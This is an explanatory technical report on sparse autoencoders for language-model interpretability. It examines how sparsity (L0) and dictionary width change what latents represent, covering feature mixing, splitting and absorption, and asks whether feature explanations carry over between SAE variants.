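# How sparsity and width settings of sparse autoencoders affect feature explanations and their reuse across releases

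## What sparse autoencoders, sparsity settings and feature explanations are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large set. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as a country or a programming language, and public sites attach a short written explanation to each one. The method descends from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). By mid-2024, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

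The developer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses how many features it has (its width) and how many are active at a time (its sparsity). Developers often publish several SAEs for the same layer of a model, changing only these two settings. The resulting SAEs contain different features, so an explanation written for one SAE may not fit another.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

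A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. Such vectors can be read at several places in a layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses three: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block (the MLP), and the residual stream, which carries information from each layer to all later ones.

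Interpreting the vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The five directions overlap,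 so one active feature looks a little like several others, but the network can tolerate this noise because rarely active features are seldom active at the same time. A space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of this applies to real models. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, because features that don't line up with the neurons would produce one even without superposition. Still, the idea of superposition explains the design of an SAE. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of very many, a method that looks for such a sum may find those directions.

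### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. An SAE has two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by W_enc, a matrix with M rows, where M is much larger than n, and adds b_enc, a list of M biases. This gives M raw scores, called pre-activations. The activation function σ sets most of them to zero and leaves f(x), a list of M non-negative strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own column of W_dec and adds up the results with a bias b_dec to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of W_dec, the second line is x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M, where nearly all the f terms are zero.

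A latent is one of these M units. Its encoder row and bias, together with σ, determine which tokens it fires on, and its decoder column gives the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Because the encoder and decoder weights are separate, two latents can have almost the same decoder direction and still fire on different text.

Training adjusts all of this to lower a loss which, in the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, is

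L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows as f(x) becomes less sparse, and λ, the sparsity coefficient, sets the penalty's weight. Some training methods add another term to revive latents that have stopped firing. For a fixed size and training method, a sparser SAE typically has higher reconstruction error.

Lieberum and colleagues compare reconstruction across layers using the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's mean error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average. What an SAE fails to reconstruct can greatly affect the model's predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with the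 reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, and the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A low reconstruction error also does not show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, but its latents would explain nothing.

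The SAE's loss has no term for whether its latents match the model's features. A feature is a property of the model's own representation and, if the superposition picture is right, exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. A latent may capture a feature, miss it or blend it with others. The definition of a feature is also unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues consider three before loosely adopting one. Older papers use "feature" for both the property and the learned unit. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" to avoid this confusion, but some releases still call it a feature, including *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. A label such as "feature 4,217" on a website nearly always refers to a latent.

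### Width and L0

Dictionary width, M, is the number of latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 16,384 (written "16k") to about a million. Some latents are "dead", meaning they never fire, so the width can overstate how many are in use. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

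L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The number active on individual tokens can vary widely. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) examines an SAE in which some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

Variants are SAEs trained with different settings on the same layer and site of the same model, and a release is a published set of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor release for the Gemma 3 models, lists four widths (16k, 64k, 256k and 1m) and three target L0 values (10, 50 and 150) for the residual stream at four selected layers of each model, which makes twelve combinations for the same activations. Dividing L0 by width gives the share of tokens on which the average latent fires. This is about one token in 109 at width 16k and L0 150, and about one in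 105,000 at width 1m and L0 10. Latents that differ this much in how often they fire are unlikely to respond to the same things, even if their labels match.

### How trainers set L0

Early SAEs used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative pre-activations with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. Their penalty was the L1 norm, the sum of all the strengths. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it pushes every strength below its proper value. Shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match would also lower the penalty without changing which latents fire or what they reconstruct, so trainers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1. They control L0 indirectly by choosing λ, and measure it after training.

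TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models at large scale, remove the sparsity penalty. The activation function keeps the k largest pre-activations at each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is k and the loss is reconstruction error alone. The drawback is that an uninformative token gets as many latents as an informative one. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so k becomes the average number of active latents per token. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this rule with one fixed cut-off for all latents, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate the cut-off from the smallest values kept in a number of batches. With a fixed cut-off, the average number of active latents can differ from k on text unlike the training data.

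JumpReLU SAEs, the type in both Gemma Scope releases, have a cut-off for each latent. The function is

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where z is the pre-activation and θ is a positive threshold that training adjusts separately for every latent. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.4 on tokens where its feature is absent and 2 where it is present. ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false alarm. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would silence it, but would also cut the true 2 down to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the first and leaves the second at 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this as separating the question of whether a latent is active from the question of how strongly.

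Their penalty is λ times the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they fire. This count changes in jumps as θ moves, so ordinary gradient descent can't use it to adjust θ. They instead use an approximate gradient, computed from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. Their derivation also shows that a threshold settles where the weakest activations it still lets through improve the reconstruction by just enough to offset λ. A larger λ, and so a sparser SAE, would mean higher thresholds if the rest of the SAE stayed fixed, but the rest changes too. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a somewhat different penalty and found that sparser SAEs had lower thresholds. Thresholds rose with L0, probably in part because the encoder biases rose too. The thresholds of two variants are therefore a poor guide to which is sparser.

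Reaching a particular L0 by adjusting a penalty coefficient takes trial and error. To get JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues needed coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, so their variants have round L0 values. Training can still miss the target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU SAEs trained towards an L0 of 256, with noise added before the threshold, ended at 122 and 203 in the two noisiest runs and about 30% too high in another.

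### One token, three latents, then two

A small invented case shows why changing L0 changes the latents themselves and not just how many of them fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of features such as "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Give these three features perpendicular directions, set the biases to zero, and let the activation be 3 parts country, 2 parts North America and 1 part starts-with-C, or (3, 2, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature and three active latents rebuilds it exactly:

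3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 1)

If only two latents can be active and the latents stay as they are, the best choice is to drop the weakest, which leaves (3, 2, 0) and a squared error of 1. The token "Mexico" is already (3, 2, 0), so it has no error. If both tokens are equally common, the average squared error is 0.5.

Training can lower the average error by tilting the second latent towards the direction that no longer has its own latent. If the second latent points along (0, 0.97, 0.26) instead of (0, 1, 0), the error on "Canada" falls from 1 to about 0.21, the error on "Mexico" rises from 0 to about 0.26, and the average drops to 0.23. The "North America" latent now adds a little "starts with C" every time it fires, even on "Mexico", which doesn't start with C.

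An even better solution turns the second latent into "North American country", pointing along (3, 2, 0), and has the encoder keep the plain "country" latent inactive whenever North America is present. "Canada" is then reconstructed from "North American country" and "starts with C", and "Mexico" from "North American country" alone, both with zero error. The "country" latent still fires on "France" but not on "Canada", so its label would mislead a reader who expects it to fire on both. The other tokens in a real SAE's training data determine which of these dictionaries it ends up near, but in both dictionaries the latents differ from those at three.

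Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyze a similar case with two features, where only one latent can be active per input. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. Latents that keep the features separate have an expected loss of 0.4. Mixing the features 60 to 40 in the first latent lowers the loss to 0.154.

### Explanations and their reuse

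A dashboard is a web page about one latent, on a site such as Neuronpedia. It shows the texts where the latent fires most strongly, along with some statistics. An explanation is the short phrase on that page describing what makes the latent fire. The common method for producing one is to show such texts to a language model and ask what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) outlines this method for beginners.

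The evidence behind the phrase therefore comes from one latent of one trained SAE. People still apply explanations to other SAEs, and whether this is justified is the main question in the rest of this report. Some match latents by index, looking up latent 4,217 on a page that belongs to a different variant. There is no reason for this to work, because the loss above doesn't depend on the order of the latents. Swapping two latents, together with their encoder rows, biases, thresholds and decoder columns, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Others match by name and assume that two latents labelled "North America" are the same. More careful users look for the latent in the second SAE whose decoder direction is closest to the first, usually by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). This method has some basis, since the decoder direction is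 what a latent contributes. But the tilted "North America" latent in the example has a cosine of 0.97 with the original and still adds "starts with C" to "Mexico".

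## How the sparsity setting changes what a latent represents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features in an average activation, whereas papers on SAEs have usually treated any reasonably low value as acceptable. It argues that an SAE trained far from the correct value learns latents that blend several features. If so, some of those latents may be too mixed for any short phrase to describe.

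### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with artificial activations built from features they chose. They therefore knew the average number of features active per input, which they call the true L0. Their smaller model has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f0, tends to appear with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), and those four are unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

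A second SAE was then trained with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK permits because it fixes only the average number of active latents. Training started from the correct solution, so a wrong result could not be due to training getting stuck before reaching it. The SAE still drifted away from that solution. The latents for f1 to f4 each gained a positive component of f0 and no component of one another. When the correlation was reversed, so that f0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same four latents gained a negative component of f0. This mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger or L0 fell, and it disappeared when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features.

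A latent can also contain a negative share of another feature. The paper's example is a "French poetry" latent that contains a little of "minus Harry Potter", because the two subjects are unrelated. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so an SAE with too low an L0 could pick up a great many of these negative components.

The larger toy model has 50 features with a random pattern of positive and negative correlations. The most common feature appears in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%, and the true L0 is 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

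How L0 changed during training also affected which features the SAE learned. When L0 started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When L0 started at 2 and increased to 11, many latents stayed wrong, even though L0 was correct for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. Two SAEs with the same published L0 can therefore differ because L0 changed differently during their training.

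### Why mixing lowers the error

A small calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose the latent for f1 fires with strength 1 whenever f1 is present. In a share q of those cases f0 is present too, but the limit on L0 leaves no room for a second latent. Let the f1 latent add f1 + a·f0 to the reconstruction. The squared error is (1 − a)² when f0 is present and a² when it is absent, so the average is

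q(1 − a)² + (1 − q)a² = q − 2qa + a²

The error is lowest at a = q, where the direction is f1 + q·f0 and the error is q(1 − q). The pure f1 direction has an error of q. For q = 0.6, the errors are 0.24 and 0.60, and the cosine between the best direction and f1 is 1/√1.36, or about 0.86.

In a trained SAE, f0 normally has its own latent, and the limit blocks that latent on only some tokens. When both latents fire, the extra f0 in f1's latent does no harm, because the f0 latent can fire at 1 − a instead of 1. The best value of a therefore depends only on the remaining cases. If f0 is present but its latent is blocked in a share u of f1's firings, and f0 is absent in a share v, the best value is u/(u + v). With f0 still present in 60% of f1's firings, v is 0.4, and the results are as follows.

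| How often the limit shuts out the f0 latent when both features are present | Best a | Cosine with f1 | Error with mixing | Error without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Half the time | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| One time in six | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower L0 keeps more latents from activating, so the f1 latent tilts further in a sparser variant. Every cosine in the table is high, so matching latents by decoder direction would not reveal this tilt, just as it would not for the "North America" latent described earlier.

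The tilt can also affect explanations. If the encoder direction matches the decoder direction, the most tilted latent in the table has a pre-activation of 0.86 on text with f1 alone and 1.37 on text with both f0 and f1. Nearly all of the strongest examples on its dashboard would then contain f0, and a language model asked what they have in common might name the combination or just f0.

The calculation so far omits the decoder bias and predicts mixing even between unrelated features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not find. The bias probably explains the mismatch. It can add a fixed amount of f0 on every token, so the f1 latent only has to add the difference between how often f0 appears with f1 and how often it appears without f1. Suppose f0 has no latent and appears in 60% of inputs with f1 and 30% of inputs without it. The best bias then adds 0.3 of f0, and the f1 latent adds another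 0.3. If the percentages are instead 20% with f1 and 50% without it, the bias adds 0.5 and the latent subtracts 0.3. If they are equal, the latent adds no f0. These signs match those in the toy experiments.

### What the two theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove two theorems about a simplified SAE that has no biases and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. The first covers the two-feature case described earlier, where only one latent can be active per input. They show that if the two features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them.

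The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent for each. If there is a chance that latent i fires while feature j is present but latent j misses the top K, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum. Tilting latent i slightly towards feature j lowers the expected error, at a rate of twice the probability of that event times the average product of the two features' strengths. Gradient descent that starts at the correct dictionary will therefore move away from it.

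The theorem applies whenever some input has more than K active features, which is a broader condition than the one in the paper's summary, an L0 below the true L0. True L0 is an average, so if the number of active features varies between inputs, some inputs will exceed K even when K equals the true L0. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the correct dictionary would then not be stable at any L0 near the average. BatchTopK avoids this by letting the number of active latents vary between tokens. The paper uses BatchTopK in its experiments and says the results should also hold for TopK, but does not test this.

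The theorem also supports only the positive mixing in the toy results. The strengths in the proof are all positive, so their product is positive and the tilt is always towards the missing feature. The paper also remarks that the same argument yields negative components for features that tend not to occur together. This does not follow from the proof, so the evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiments.

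### Why reconstruction plots can mislead

In the larger toy model, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0.

Most papers compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and readers take the design with the lower curve to be the better one. In the toy model, this would lead them to reject the correct dictionary, which has the higher error at every L0 below 11. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanied the paper, gives an extreme case. At an L0 of 1, the latents of a trained SAE have virtually no relation to the true features, yet the SAE reconstructs better than the correct dictionary.

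SAEs can reconstruct activations well without learning the correct features, even when L0 isn't unusually low. On synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### When L0 is too high

Too high an L0 causes a different kind of damage. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. When the autoencoder's L0 was 6, some latents were slightly off, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but they did not systematically blend correlated features. In another run, L0 fell gradually from 10 to 2. The latents for rare features were the worst affected while L0 was above 5, and those for common features broke first once it dropped below 5.

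The post's explanation is that spare latents allow many different dictionaries to reconstruct the data perfectly, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Take two perpendicular features, A and B, and two latents that point along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input containing only A is

1.04 × (1, −0.2) + 0.21 × (−0.2, 1) ≈ (1, 0)

The reconstruction error is zero apart from rounding, as it would be with the correct dictionary, but two latents fire where one would be enough. At the true L0, the second latent cannot fire on such inputs, so the tilt increases the error. At a higher L0, both latents can fire and the tilt adds no error. The B latent then fires weakly on text that contains only A, although its strongest examples may still look right.

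*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45, on synthetic activations generated from 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies. As L0 rose, recall rose and precision fell. Latents fired on more of the inputs where their feature was present, but a larger share of their firings came on inputs without it. So even when a label is correct, a latent in a sparse SAE will often fail to fire on texts that fit the label, while a latent in a dense SAE will often fire on texts that don't.

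A single L0 may also suit some latents but not others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training activations projected onto each decoder direction in BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. If latents contain little of other features, most projections should be close to zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but there was also a large hump of projections above 10. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so that an L0 of 750 was too low for the first group and too high for the second. They inferred this from a histogram, and there is no list of true features to check it against.

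BatchTopK is more prone to this problem than JumpReLU because all its latents share one cut-off. A BatchTopK SAE can partly compensate through its encoder biases, though this also impairs correct firings, as described earlier. In the paper's experiments, these biases varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs did much better at high L0.

In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs also ended up close to the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. The paper attributes this to a training method that Anthropic published in 2025. The result may not apply to Gemma Scope 2, whose penalty for missing a target L0 would probably pull the SAE away from the L0 it would otherwise settle at.

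### Estimating the right L0 for a language model

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, c_dec, which is the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of decoder directions. They reason that latents which have absorbed the same feature are no longer perpendicular. In the example above, f1 + 0.6·f0 and f2 + 0.6·f0 have a cosine of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, while f1 and f2 alone have a cosine of zero.

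In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0, and this stayed roughly true when the features shared only 40 dimensions and so overlapped. For SAEs with only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. A narrow SAE therefore has a lower best L0 than a wide one trained on the same activations. A release that offers the same L0 values at every width, as Gemma Scope 2 does at its four selected layers, is unlikely to be equally close to the right value at each width.

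The language-model tests used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can predict a property of a text from just a few latents. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, and the minimum fell within the flat range. The paper therefore uses the "elbow", the point just before c_dec rises sharply as L0 falls. The elbow and the peak in probing performance were both near an L0 of 200 for both models. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and at about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

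They acknowledge that c_dec is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than at finding the best one, because some curves have very broad minima. It also doesn't fully agree with probing, especially at high L0. They recommend using it with other evidence, and think the case for it is strongest in fields such as biology, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

Sparse probing is a shaky check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on sparse probing. If so, a peak near 200 shows which SAE is most useful to a classifier, but is little evidence that its latents match the model's features. Still, the elbow and the peak agree on two models, which would not easily happen by chance. The steep rise of c_dec at low L0 is the best-supported part of the result, because it appeared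 in both models and matches the toy experiments.

### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that most of the SAEs researchers use have too low an L0. They plotted the recorded L0 values of SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Most were below 100, while they estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is about 200 to 250.

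That estimate comes from a few layers of two small models, at one width. The SAEs in the plot cover other models and layers, and the results behind the estimate imply that the best L0 changes with width. The claim is well supported for SAEs of similar width on the tested layers, and is a reasonable guess for the rest. Gemma Scope 2's L0 targets for these layers are all below 200, but those SAEs are for Gemma 3, and the tests used Gemma 2.

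The closest thing to a replication is *SynthSAEBench*, by the same two authors, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Its synthetic model has a true L0 of 34, but they describe an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most of the SAEs they trained on it. This fits the narrow-SAE result, since those SAEs had one latent for every four features. It also means that even if somebody could measure a model's true L0, it would not be the right setting for training an SAE.

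Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, provides some independent theoretical support by working out what an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can leave out of its reconstruction. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to take on some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A feature without its own latent can stay out of the reconstruction if it varies widely while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty also loosens the limits on what the dictionary may leave out. Greater sparsity under an L1 penalty therefore doesn't always mean more blending, and the amount of blending depends on how the missing feature relates to the features that have latents. Dorrell studies ideal solutions without an encoder, so the theory doesn't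 directly cover TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

The best sparsity setting can also depend on the task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used very small SAEs, with 128 latents, to adjust for confounding factors in text when estimating causal effects. Sparser SAEs generally gave estimates with smaller errors, while less sparse ones gave better coverage, which usually means how often an interval contains the true value. We can infer little about the SAEs on Neuronpedia from ones this small, but a user with a specific task may reasonably choose an L0 that suits it without worrying about recovering the true features.

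A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* agreed that there is a correct L0, but only insofar as the goal is to recover the true features. The commenter also asked what happens if a model has a nearly endless series of ever rarer and less important features, but later withdrew the question as being about width. The reply was that L0 concerns how many features are active at once, which is hopefully a small number regardless of the total. This answer holds if each feature is clearly on or off. If most tokens contain a long tail of faintly active features, the count depends on how strongly a feature must activate to be counted, and the "correct" L0 becomes a range.

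### What low L0 does to steering

Many people use latents to steer a model, adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. Mixing matters more for steering than for reading. The f1 latent with a = 0.6 has a decoder direction, scaled to length 1, of about 0.86·f1 + 0.51·f0. Adding ten units of it adds 8.6 units of f1 and 5.1 of f0, whether or not f0 belongs in the text. When the SAE reconstructs a token's activations, other latents can offset the unwanted f0, but steering with this latent alone leaves all of it in.

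Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that steering with a single latent can push a model towards combinations it never saw in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. Negative components in a latent may be worse, because the opposite of a feature's direction need not correspond to any concept. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results, but they ran no steering experiments. Comparing steering results from SAEs trained on the same layer at different L0 values would test this directly.

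### One SAE for several sparsity levels

If each L0 gives a different dictionary, one way out is to train a single dictionary that works at many of them. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, call their version HierarchicalTopK. At each token it ranks the active latents by strength, and then reconstructs the activation from the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on up to K. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents, the loss is the average error over all these budgets:

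L = (1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

The "Canada" activation from earlier, (3, 2, 1), has three separate latents. Using only the strongest latent leaves a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, using the strongest two leaves 1, and using all three leaves 0, so the loss, which is the average of these errors, is 2. The loss of an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 3 would include only the final 0. The extra terms add little computation to training, and including only every eighth budget gave equally good results.

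A single HierarchicalTopK SAE, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B with 65,536 latents and K = 128, reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k values of 32, 64 and 128. This held at every L0 up to 128. The toy experiments give reason to doubt this kind of comparison, so the results about the latents are more interesting.

A user can lower k on any TopK SAE after training without changing the decoder directions. If k drops from 128 to 32, each latent fires on a subset of the tokens where it fired before and loses its weaker firings, because the 32 strongest latents at a token are also among the 128 strongest. An explanation based on a latent's strongest examples therefore has a good chance of still applying. But in an ordinary SAE, many latents lose nearly all of their firings. When Balagansky and colleagues reduced k on TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained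 at k = 128, the number of latents firing less than once in 100,000 tokens grew quickly. The HierarchicalTopK SAE kept significantly more of its latents in use.

Detection scores test whether a judge model can use a latent's explanation to tell texts on which the latent fires from other texts. With TopK and BatchTopK, SAEs trained at k = 128 tended to score lower than those trained at k = 32. The HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at both settings. This helps anyone who reuses explanations, because one set can serve every L0 up to 128. As the authors acknowledge, the tests cover only one model and rely on automated scores.

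The lower detection scores at k = 128 and the claim that L0 should be near 200 can both hold, because a detection score depends on which texts a latent fires on, while the mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong* is in the decoder direction. A latent can fire on an easily described set of texts and still add a little of several other features to the reconstruction each time.

HierarchicalTopK may well have this problem. All of its budgets are below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same layer, although their SAEs had half as many latents. The smallest budgets also favour merged latents. In the "Canada" example, a single latent along (3, 2, 1) would reduce the loss for that token from 2 to 0. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a related experiment on the toy model with a true L0 of about 5, in which the loss added the error at an L0 of 4 to the error at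 an L0 of 8. Weighting the two errors equally improved the latents, but they still mixed features. The SAE recovered the true features exactly when the error at the higher L0 had 20 times as much weight. HierarchicalTopK gives every budget the same weight, and Balagansky and colleagues did not test whether its latents mix correlated features, so the labels that carry over from one L0 to another may describe mixtures of features.

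## How dictionary width changes what a latent represents

Changing an SAE's width changes its latents. If L0 (the average number of latents active per token) stays the same, some of them have to change, because the average fraction of tokens on which a latent fires equals L0 divided by the width.

### The same L0 in a small and a large dictionary

L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates. At an L0 of 50, the average latent therefore fires on about one token in 328 if the SAE has 16,384 latents, and about one in 21,000 if it has 1,048,576.

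Suppose a developer trains a 16k SAE and a 1m SAE, both with an L0 of 50, meaning that an average of 50 latents fire on each token. If the wide SAE contained all of the narrow SAE's latents, firing exactly as before, they would account for all 50. Some of them must therefore disappear or fire less often, unless the 1,032,192 extra latents are all dead. If each extra latent fires on only one token in 50,000, together they account for about 21 of the 50, and the original latents must fire roughly 40% less. Keeping the 16k SAE's average firing rate per latent at width 1m would take an L0 of 3,200.

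In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty and widths from 768 to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44 in all eight, so the average latent fires on about one token in 22 in the narrowest SAE and one in 2,200 in the widest.

The arithmetic leaves open which latents lose firings, and on which tokens.

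### Splitting

A general latent in a narrow SAE may have no single counterpart in a wider one. In the standard example, from Bricken and colleagues (2023) and cited by Leask and colleagues, a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three instead, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

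A reader who reuses the narrow latent's label, "base64", for the digits latent will expect it to fire on all base64 text. Only ten of the 64 characters are digits, so in random base64, read one character at a time, the latent would fail to fire on about 84% of characters. The mistake is hard to notice because every example on that latent's dashboard is base64. Reusing "digits in base64" for the narrow latent is also wrong, but easier to notice because its dashboard would show letters among the examples.

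Sparsity, like width, affects splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with 16k latents and an L0 of 105 had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To count such splits, they trained classifiers to predict a token's first letter from only the best k latents. They recorded a split when an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits. Chanin and colleagues consider these splits fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and some users may prefer the finer distinction.

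### Absorption

Splitting removes the general latent, whereas absorption keeps it but stops it from firing on some cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 latents does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each have their own latent.

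Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a task with clear right answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on the word "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. Because it fires about five times as strongly, it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

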